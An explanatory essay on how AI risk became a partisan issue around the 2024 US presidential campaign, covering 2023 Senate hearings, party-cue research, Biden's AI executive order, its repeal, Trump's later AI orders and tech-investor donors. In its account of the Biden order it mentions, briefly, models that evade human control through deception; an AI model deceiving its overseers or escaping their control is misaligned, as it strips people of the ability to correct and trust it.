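# How AI risk became a party issue in the 2024 US presidential campaign

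## AI risk in American politics before the 2024 campaign

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes severe harm, up to human extinction. AI safety is research, rules and advocacy to prevent such harm. Few American politicians discussed either before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Republicans and Democrats mostly worked together when Congress took up the subject in 2023. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the Republican platform promised to repeal President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Elon Musk and a group of technology investors backed Donald Trump. Democrats defended safety rules but disagreed about how strict the rules should be.

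Partisan coding is the process by which a position comes to signal membership of one party, whatever its content. For example, a call for limits on carbon emissions is a fair guide to an American's party. In early 2023, worry about AI was a much weaker guide.

### The cross-party work of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Altman said that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Blumenthal described the senators' approach as "very deeply and broadly bipartisan" (official record, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*,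 2024). He had some grounds for saying so, because the senators who supported a new federal agency for AI included, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Republican Lindsey Graham as well as the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and two of the field's most honoured scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to the preamble, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the signatories hoped to make this easier (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

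Hawley circulated five principles for AI legislation in June, and Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called the issue a rare chance for major bipartisan action in Congress. On 8 September he and Blumenthal announced a joint framework for a law. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, lists its five parts: licensing under an independent oversight body, legal liability for harms, national security, transparency, and protection of consumers and children. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal called it the first tough, comprehensive blueprint for enforceable AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

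The subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on 12 September, the day before the Senate's first AI forum (Crowell & Moring, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, convened the forums, and two Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, helped organise them. Executives, researchers and advocates briefed senators there in private.

Congress enacted none of these plans in 2023, so the agreement was never tested by a vote on a binding law. It was also incomplete. In May 2024, *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) described a division between "AI regulation optimists", who thought government could write rules for unprecedented risks, and "AI regulation skeptics", who feared that rules would stifle innovation and entrench the largest firms. The division ran through both parties, so six months before the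 election a politician's party was a poor guide to his or her position on AI rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both wanted to strengthen existing agencies instead of creating a new one. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, had found no common ground on app stores or online news but wrote an AI accountability bill together. Perault's author note lists him as head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm on the skeptical side, but these examples do not depend on his views.

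### Two meanings of "safety"

People who worried about AI "safety" in 2023 also had different harms in mind. The signatories of the extinction statement were concerned with human extinction. Blumenthal, opening the May hearing, listed other harms: weaponised disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes. Perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was the displacement of millions of workers. Fortune (2023) described similar public concerns at the time, most prominently falsehoods, copyright and jobs. Hawley came closer to the larger danger when he asked whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and power, or the atom bomb. Yet his office's account of the hearing, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), led with election integrity and company liability.

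Blumenthal and Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* covered both kinds of harm with a single licensing requirement. Companies would need a licence for "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)", the kind of system that worried the extinction statement's signatories, and for models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which raise concerns about surveillance and civil rights. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) reproduced the clause. The framework's "safety brakes" were notice to people when AI makes decisions about them and a right to human review, which would do nothing to stop a catastrophe.

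There was a practical case for combining these risks. In May, Blumenthal proposed testing systems before release, disclosing their known risks and letting outside researchers examine them, which would help against both fraud and disaster. Defining AI risk broadly also helped build a broad coalition. Blumenthal and Hawley still used the broad definition in 2025, when they proposed a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that Hawley defended the programme by citing national security, civil liberties and labour protections.

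But both parties later took advantage of how broad the term "safety" was. Republicans could attack it as a cover for policing speech and bias, while Democrats could use it to group protections for workers and consumers with protection from catastrophe. A politician could therefore denounce AI safety in one sense without addressing the other, and a listener might not notice the difference.

### How a position becomes a party marker

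A party cue is a signal from a party leader that shows supporters which position their party holds. People use these cues because they don't have time to study every political issue. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes them as shortcuts that make decisions easier, especially on subjects that scientists understand far better than most citizens do. AI risk is clearly one of these subjects.

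The political scientist John Zaller built the best-known model of the process in a 1992 book. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, people receive political messages to the extent that they follow politics, accept those that suit their existing loyalties, and answer pollsters by sampling whatever considerations come to mind. The model predicts that the best-informed partisans will divide most, because they hear the cues most clearly. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) reports that in 2007, when George W. Bush was running a deficit, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal deficit a very important problem. In 2011, when Barack Obama was running one, Republicans were more likely to say so, and the gap was widest among the well informed. The cue affected how important people thought the issue was as well as their opinion about it, and it depended on who held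 the White House.

Gabriel Lenz, another political scientist, studied whether voters' policy views come before or after their choice of candidate. For his 2012 book *Follow the Leader?* he used repeated interviews with the same people, and found that voters mostly choose a candidate for other reasons, such as the economy, and then adopt the candidate's policies. In an article for YouGov that year, he illustrated this with a single survey. Among respondents who knew where the parties stood on abortion, 74% of those who wanted it always legal approved of Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, against 14% of those who wanted it never legal, although the two issues are unrelated. The pattern disappeared among the roughly 40% who did not know the parties' positions. Lenz acknowledged that one survey cannot show which opinion changed to match the vote, so the repeated interviews are stronger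 evidence. Experiments support the same conclusion. In one, summarised in EGAP's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S.*, a letter in which a politician simply stated a position made voters more likely to support a policy they had opposed, and adding a long justification had no detectable further effect.

Looking back at his model, Zaller thought he had overrated the opinions people take from party leaders. He concluded from Lenz's work that partisans "parrot the party line" but give it little weight when they vote. He also stressed opinions that leaders cannot easily shift. Attitudes on abortion are about as stable as party loyalty, and when the parties took sides, some well-informed people changed party rather than their view. Someone who already cared a great deal about AI risk might do the same. In Zaller's revised account, interest groups and activists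 shape party cues by fighting their way into a party's coalition and pressing it to adopt their cause, while politicians watch for what voters may punish at the next election.

Voters may also miss the cue, at least for a while. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, describe the order in which a party system rearranges itself around an issue. Most issues lie dormant, but occasionally the two parties' politicians move apart on one. Voters must then notice the difference and care enough about it to feel warmer towards one party and colder towards the other. The parties' supporters sort themselves into opposing camps only after both of these steps.

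Their test case was racial desegregation between 1945 and 1980. They scored the parties on every relevant roll-call vote in Congress and compared the scores with election surveys. Democrats and Republicans in the Senate began to change places in 1959, after liberal Democrats had replaced many racially liberal northern Republicans. Yet in 1960, when a survey asked which party was likelier to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 55.9% of respondents saw no difference, and the rest split almost evenly. Carmines and Stimson gave the name "clarity" to the share of voters who saw the Democrats as more liberal minus the share who saw the reverse, and estimated that

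change in clarity = 0.58 × change in the Senate party gap four years earlier,

plus a noise term. Clarity in turn moved feelings about the parties, and once the model included those feelings, clarity had no further effect of its own on how voters sorted. The order of events is sturdier than the exact delay, since the opinion series rests on 15 surveys and a single issue. One further result matters for any later case. Supporters of the two parties went on moving apart during the 1970s, after race had ceased to be prominent on the political agenda.

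That last finding depends on the distinction between what people think about an issue and its salience, which is how much attention and priority they give it. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking for the most important problem facing the country, but Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed why the answers mislead. An issue's importance is the weight a person gives it in judging politicians, while its problem status is the distance between what the person wants and what the person gets. Answers to the question reflect the product of the two, and only for the issue where that product is highest. So mentions of AI could fall because prices rose or a war began, even if every voter cared about AI as much as before. Changing "problem" to "issue" in the question barely helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*,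 got strikingly similar answers with both wordings and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Floor speeches in Congress are a more direct record of politicians' attention, and *Time to Wake Up* (2021) counts those from 1996 to 2015 to trace how much attention each party gave to climate change.

### The example of climate change

People who fear a partisan fight over AI most often think of climate change. In 1997, 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told the polling firm Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 41% and 76%, according to *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008). The scientific consensus strengthened over the same period. A later chart by Dunlap and two co-authors puts the 1997 figures at 48% and 52%, which is still a small gap.

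Party leaders had a good deal of influence on public scepticism about climate change. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with cues from party leaders, above all Democratic ones. Republicans seem to have been reacting against Democrats as much as following their own side. A survey experiment on 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that the cues affected scepticism. If the same holds for AI, Democrats who campaign for safety rules could help make AI safety a partisan issue even if no Republican leader speaks against it.

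Total concern about climate change did not shrink when the issue became partisan, however. In March 2026, 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about it, two points below the record in a series that began in 1989, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Among Republicans the figure was 6%, the lowest Gallup has measured. Democrats and independents have worried much more since 2017 than they did from 2009 to 2016, which more than made up for the Republicans' decline. This shift may still hinder legislation, because a law usually needs votes from both parties.

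### Opposed leaders, divided voters and falling attention

Three developments in the politics of AI can each happen without the other two: leaders take opposed positions, voters' opinions divide, and attention to the issue falls. Accounts of the subject often conflate them.

The 1960 survey shows that leaders moved first and alone on race. Voters can also divide without a push from leaders, and evolution is a clearer example of this than climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who follow the news are more likely to doubt climate change, as one would expect if they were learning the doubt from leaders, but no more or less likely to reject evolution. In the 2008 presidential election, John McCain and Barack Obama both accepted that human activity was warming the planet, as Science News' *(Political)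 party animals* noted, while their supporters disagreed with each other. But other leaders in their parties were already divided. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) charts a gap in environmental voting between Republicans and Democrats in Congress that had been widening for decades.

As for attention, a recession or an epidemic can drive an issue from voters' minds though nobody has changed position on it, a point that Good Authority, a site run by political scientists, makes about immigration and crime. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh list the recession after 2008 among the reasons why climate change, like most other issues, lost salience. Attention can even slacken inside the party that has made an issue its own. In early 2026 Democrats were arguing over whether to talk less about climate and more about the cost of living, according to Inside Climate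 News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?*

The claim to test is that the 2024 campaign turned a shared worry about AI into a partisan one and thereby lowered attention to it. It is hard to show that the first change caused the second. Party conflict might instead raise attention by giving an issue speeches, money and a faction that wants to win on it, whereas a cause that everyone mildly supports is easy to postpone. A national average could also stay flat while concern rose in one party and fell in the other. If voters took as long to follow leaders on AI as they did on race, the effect of 2024 would not appear until about 2028. A party gap in the polls would therefore not establish that partisanship lowered attention. That would require measures of attention from before and after the campaign, and some reason to think that the campaign, rather than inflation or a war,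 changed them.

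## The Republican pledge to repeal Biden's AI order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the Biden AI order). An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it without one. Within five weeks of the signing, Trump promised to revoke Biden's order. The Republican Party added the promise to its platform in summer 2024, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

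### What the order required of AI companies

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly gave tasks to government agencies. Its main requirement for private companies was that developers of "dual-use foundation models" report information to the government. These were large general-purpose models that could perform, or be easily modified to perform, tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. All three are AI risks, and the last is close to what many signatories of the extinction statement feared.

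Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department chose a better test, the duty to report covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were. The limit for a cluster was 10^20 operations per second, so one running at full theoretical speed would reach the threshold for a general model in

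10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about twelve days.

Developers above the threshold had to report their training plans and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they guarded the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to copy itself. NIST also had to develop ways to measure dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology.

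Biden made the reports compulsory without a new law by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) counted his use of the act among the order's controversial features. Biden used a second emergency law to have the Commerce Department draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

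Biden's order gave no official the power to stop a company from releasing a model. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have required a licence for the most capable models, so Hawley, a leading Republican, had backed stricter rules for those models than Biden's order imposed. Critics who feared licensing could still point to one clause in the order directing the Homeland Security secretary to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training, deployment and publication of models that might help people build weapons.

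### Where "Radical Leftwing ideas" came from

Biden's order also had a section titled "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights". It asked the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. It told the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they used AI to hire, and the housing department to give similar advice on screening tenants. Other provisions encouraged regulators to have lenders check their models for bias, supported collective bargaining over AI at work, and called for recruiting AI staff from "underserved communities". Most of these provisions covered how agencies should apply existing law to new tools. But Biden also made equity one of the order's eight governing principles, and tied it to his earlier order on racial equity.

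Conservative critics noticed this. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship of conservatives, cited the racial equity order and wrote that the administration "truly showed its hand" when it connected AI policy to "radical ideas like equity". The text of the Biden AI order does connect the two.

The claim that the order was a censorship measure has much less support. *Initiative #7* (2025), by MRC Free Speech America, argued that the administration had written the order to favour Google, which it called "censorship-obsessed", and that the order encouraged a 270-day pause on research across the government. The order sets 270 days as a deadline for guidelines and reports, and contains no pause. It did list disinformation among AI's harms and ask for methods of labelling AI-generated content, which might well have seemed ominous to someone who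 already suspected officials of policing speech online. But it did not tell agencies to restrict political speech, and it warned that misuse of personal data could chill First Amendment rights.

The promise to repeal the order covered both of its halves, which had different critics. Objections to the Defense Production Act concerned the part about dangerous models, while the phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" describes, if anything, the part about discrimination.

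### From an Iowa rally to the party platform

Trump made the promise at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December, according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023). The Post Millennial quoted him telling the crowd that Biden's Homeland Security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had "admitted" to "weaponizing" AI against Americans for their political speech. He then said that on his first day he would cancel the order and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* linked the speech to a wider Republican complaint about federal money for iVerify, a United Nations programme that helps developing countries identify misinformation.

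In one sentence, Trump combined the order with an accusation against Mayorkas that did not concern anything the order required. His supporters heard about the order as a free-speech issue, and neither account of the speech reports him mentioning weapons or safety tests. The Washington Examiner reported at the time that some industry experts thought the order would be largely for show without action by Congress, while others called it government overreach.

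Trump, who had promised to repeal the order, was himself publicly worried about the dangers of AI. In an interview with Fox Business that The Washington Times (2024) reported on 2 February, he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and said there was "no real solution" to it. His example was a fabricated video in which he appeared to endorse a product. In June he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that AI was a "superpower" but also "alarming". According to Time, he worried that a fake video of a president could lead to nuclear war. His fears were mostly about deepfakes, and he showed little interest in models that escape human control.

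Between these two interviews, in late February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it produced racially diverse figures when asked for pictures of people who had almost all been white, including German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Trump had made his pledge almost three months earlier, so the dispute did not cause it, and Biden's AI order had not told Google to adjust its images. But the dispute gave conservatives a vivid example of politically slanted AI, and made their fear of it much easier to explain than a clause about tenant screening did. Seventeen months later, Trump's order against "woke AI" opened with the example of a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings.

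The pledge became party policy in July. According to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*, a committee of the Republican National Committee voted on the platform on 8 July, and the convention's delegates formally adopted it on 15 July. Time misdated the adoption to 8 June. The platform had two sentences on AI, which Fortune (2024) quoted in full. The first promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, on the grounds that it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. The second committed Republicans to "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

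The plank reduced Trump's proposed ban on AI censorship to the words "Free Speech" and added a complaint about innovation. Of its complaints, that one was closest to the interests of the technology investors who publicly endorsed Trump that month, although he had pledged to repeal the order seven months before they endorsed him. The plank gave voters an official cue about the party's position, but a weak one. Time described it as buried among positions on abortion, immigration and crime, and Fortune observed that AI was not yet a top concern for voters.

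On 16 July the Washington Post reported that allies of Trump had drafted an order to replace Biden's. It proposed "Manhattan Projects" for military technology and an immediate review of burdensome regulations. It also proposed industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries, so even people preparing for the repeal wanted somebody to test advanced AI.

### Safety or overreach

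The pledge can be read as a sign that Republicans had turned against AI safety, mainly because they promised to repeal the whole order. If they had objected only to the equity provisions, they could have offered to keep the reports on dangerous models, but their platform included no such offer. Time reported that some AI experts were worried for this reason.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the plank differently. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he called it an "unsurprising response" to Biden's use of "so much unilateral authority". He argued that the order "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action", and that the White House should have worked with Congress first. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he also objected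 to making AI laws "by executive decree". Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also thought Republicans were rejecting executive overreach and control of speech.

Trump's interviews and his allies' draft order support this second reading. Thierer's history is less convincing. Mehlman and Perault found that attitudes to AI rules still cut across both parties in May 2024, more than six months after Biden signed the order, so it had not politicised the issue very quickly. Congress had also not been close to passing a law that the order could derail. The objection to government by decree proved selective too, since Trump, once in office, signed at least seven executive orders on AI by the end of September 2026.

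But Thierer may be right about the mechanism. If Congress had required the same reports by law, with Republican votes, Trump could not have cancelled them on his own, and some Republicans would have had a reason to defend them. Because Biden acted alone, the first national rule on dangerous models was associated with him, and Republicans could oppose it without taking any view on whether the models were dangerous.

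The two readings also imply different policies under a Republican administration. If the party objected to overreach and speech control, Trump's officials would be expected to remove the equity provisions and the mandatory requirements but keep some testing of dangerous models. If it rejected AI safety, they would be expected to end the testing as well.

### Repeal and replacement in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, through an executive order that cancelled dozens of Biden's actions. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, according to legal notes compiled by CounselStack. Biden, by contrast, had left Trump's first-term AI orders in force, as Route Fifty noted.

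By then agencies had carried out much of the Biden AI order. They had appointed chief AI officers, and Stanford University researchers judged their progress better than under Trump's earlier orders, which agencies had carried out unevenly. Defense One (2024) had already listed two civil rights results: guidance on the government's use of AI in areas such as benefits, and a rule against discrimination by AI systems in health programmes. According to Fortune (2025), one major piece still in force required developers of the most powerful models to share details with the government before release. The repeal therefore had its most immediate effect on the provision closest to AI risk, which Trump had not singled out for criticism in Iowa. The equity provisions that had drawn the anger had largely produced guidance and reports, which officials would have to withdraw one at a time.

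Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed a replacement. The new order (Federal Register, 2025) told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order and to write an action plan. It also told agencies to revise or rescind whatever conflicted with American leadership in AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards, called the order a "placeholder" and concluded that Trump's priority was "out-innovating the rest of the world". Michigan Public (2025) contrasted the revoked order with Biden's policy on data centres, which Trump kept until July.

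Vice President JD Vance went further than the platform, which had attacked a Democratic order, by attacking safety as a priority. At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that not all safety concerns would be dropped, but his speech still gave Republicans looking for a party cue a much clearer one than the platform had.

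The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models. Biden's AI order did not create the institute, so the order's repeal did not abolish it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre continued to test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies.

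In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, Ball and his colleagues separated the two meanings of safety more deliberately, cutting the parts that conservatives called left-wing and keeping an interest in catastrophic misuse. The plan's three pillars were innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its framework for managing AI risks. It also directed the renamed centre to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, for national security risks, and recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems.

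Trump signed three AI orders on the same day in 2025. Two promoted AI exports and the building of data centres, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. The third, which the White House published as "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only language models designed to be truthful and ideologically neutral. This was the closest Trump came to his Iowa promise to stop the government from using AI against citizens' speech, but the order instead used the government's buying power to influence what companies' models would write. Although it applied only to federal purchases, it made the political content of AI a matter for the president.

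### The 2026 order and what survived

For the next year, Trump's main AI measures aimed to remove rules, including a December 2025 order against state AI laws. New cyber capabilities then drew his attention back to dangerous models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributed the change to systems such as Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that had exposed serious weaknesses in software.

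The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May 2026 with executives from several AI companies, but Trump cancelled it. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he would not do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It asked companies for 30 days of early access to their models, down from 90 in a previous draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). But Trump's objections may have changed the order less than this suggests. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the final text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled ceremony.

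The text, in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows a direct comparison with the order that Trump had repealed.

| | Biden AI order, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Must report to the government | May give the government access |
| Models covered | Dual-use models, with an interim threshold of 10^26 operations | Models above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
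| Dangers that define these models | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Timing | Throughout development | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Who sets the test | NIST, in guidelines | The director of the National Security Agency, using classified benchmarks |
| Civil rights | A guiding principle and a full section | No provisions |

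Order 14409 also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Biden's order had not created any such requirement either, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's partnership with industry.

Journalists disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated the request for early access as a sharp reversal. Axios thought Trump had postponed the question of rules, because the order did not compel companies to share anything. Both have a point, since an administration whose vice president had disparaged worry about safety was now asking to examine dangerous models before their release, but companies could refuse. Juan Londoño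 of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach and called the order "a step in the right direction", so some opponents of regulation could accept voluntary testing.

Government testing of dangerous models survived the repeal, in the renamed centre and later in Order 14409, but the compulsory reports, the published computing threshold and the equity provisions were dropped. This fits the view that Republicans objected to overreach better than the view that they rejected AI safety altogether. However, the range of dangers covered also narrowed, which objections to overreach do not explain. Biden's definition of a dangerous model included one that deceives its overseers, which Trump's order does not mention. The administration's message was more hostile to AI safety than its policy, and Republican voters were much more likely to hear Vance's speech or the phrase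 "woke AI" than to learn about a testing programme at NIST.

The new programme was also hard for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials had completed the voluntary framework, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not published it. On 29 September, Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page accord. This followed what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". His AI adviser, David Sacks, credited him with getting the companies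 to accept responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The accord refers to possible future "laws or regulations" but does not specify any.

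## Technology donors on the right and Elon Musk

Trump promised to repeal the Biden AI order seven months before the best-known investors of the tech right endorsed him, so he did not make the promise in return for their money. The tech right are technology investors and founders who backed Trump in 2024 and mostly oppose AI regulation. They gave a reason for repeal unrelated to censorship, and some of them later helped decide Trump's AI policy. Musk gave far more than the others, but he does not fit the group well because he had warned for years that AI might destroy civilisation.

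### Andreessen Horowitz's single issue

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On 14 December 2023, twelve days after Trump's speech in Iowa, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would support political candidates for the first time. He described the partners as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone with an optimistic view of technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies".

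Horowitz's single issue covered cryptocurrency, biotechnology and AI. He wanted clearer rules for cryptocurrency and lighter ones for biotechnology, and he put the word "safety" in quotation marks when he wrote about medical regulation. He wanted AI to obey existing law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". Six weeks earlier, Biden's order had set its reporting threshold in FLOPs, a count of arithmetic operations. Horowitz was therefore objecting to the order's provisions on dangerous models rather than those on discrimination.

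Horowitz's announcement favoured neither party. Both parties were still divided over AI rules at the time, and the policy he announced could have led his firm to fund mostly Democrats.

### The San Francisco fundraiser and "Little Tech"

On 6 June 2024 two other technology investors, David Sacks and Chamath Palihapitiya, held a fundraiser for Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco. Tickets cost $50,000, or $300,000 with extras such as a photograph with Trump, according to NBC Connecticut. The event reportedly raised $12 million (Fortune, 2024). Sacks told Fox News the next day that Biden's hostility to cryptocurrency and AI was driving investors towards Trump. *Top Silicon Valley investor predicts 'cascade' of Trump support* (Lopez, 2024) reported that he also insisted their support was not transactional. In December Trump made him "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. *OpenAI's nightmare* (Goldman,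 2024) treated the appointment as a threat to Sam Altman's company. The appointment gave a host of the fundraiser authority over the two policy areas he had complained about, though it does not prove that there was a bargain.

A month after the fundraiser, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out their case against the federal government in *The Little Tech Agenda*. "Little Tech" was their name for startups. They still promised to judge politicians "regardless of party". They gave six examples of hostility to startups, only one of which concerned AI. The others were investigations of blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop certain customers, obstacles to selling startups to larger firms, government purchasing that favoured established companies, and a proposed tax on investment gains. Their complaint about AI was mostly about what might happen next. They wrote that agencies had already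 used "brute force" against blockchain companies and were only now gaining approval to do the same to AI.

Andreessen and Horowitz's complaint about mergers was in tension with their other complaints. They accused big companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. Yet they wanted startups to be free to sell themselves to those companies, which is one of the main ways venture capitalists make money. Andreessen also sat on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies.

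### Why the founders endorsed Trump

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump on 16 July in a 90-minute podcast. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said. Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, highlighted three arguments, about tax, AI and cryptocurrency.

Andreessen called the Biden administration's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains "sort of the final straw". These gains are increases in the value of assets their owners have not sold. The rate would be 25% a year, with a threshold of $100 million. A founder above the threshold whose shares rose by $200 million on paper after a new investment would owe $50 million in cash, and might have to sell part of the company to pay it. Andreessen predicted that the tax would end venture capital.

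On AI, he accused Biden of creating "an OPEC of AI", after the cartel of oil-producing countries. He also described a conversation in which officials said the government had "classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" and could do the same to any mathematics that was "leading in a bad direction". If officials said this, they were describing powers far beyond those in the Biden AI order, which required reports and did not restrict research or limit the number of AI companies.

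The founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, of trying to crush the cryptocurrency industry one lawsuit at a time, without setting clear rules. Horowitz described their firm as the world's largest investor in blockchain companies.

They had also dined with Trump for three hours at his New Jersey golf club about ten days before. According to podcast passages quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Trump told them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, because a Chinese victory would be very bad for the world. In the quoted passages, Andreessen only read out the platform's promise on AI and said that they had "confirmed" it with Trump, but Techdirt, a technology blog highly critical of both men, took them to mean that Trump had rewritten part of his platform after the dinner. The dinner took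 place within days of the platform vote on 8 July, so the two men might have influenced the wording about innovation, though not the much older promise of repeal.

### The disputed meeting with Biden officials

After the election, Andreessen gave the podcaster Joe Rogan a more dramatic explanation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he said officials had told him in a meeting not to bother starting AI companies, because the government would allow only "two or three companies" and control them. When Rogan asked what a person does after such a meeting, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

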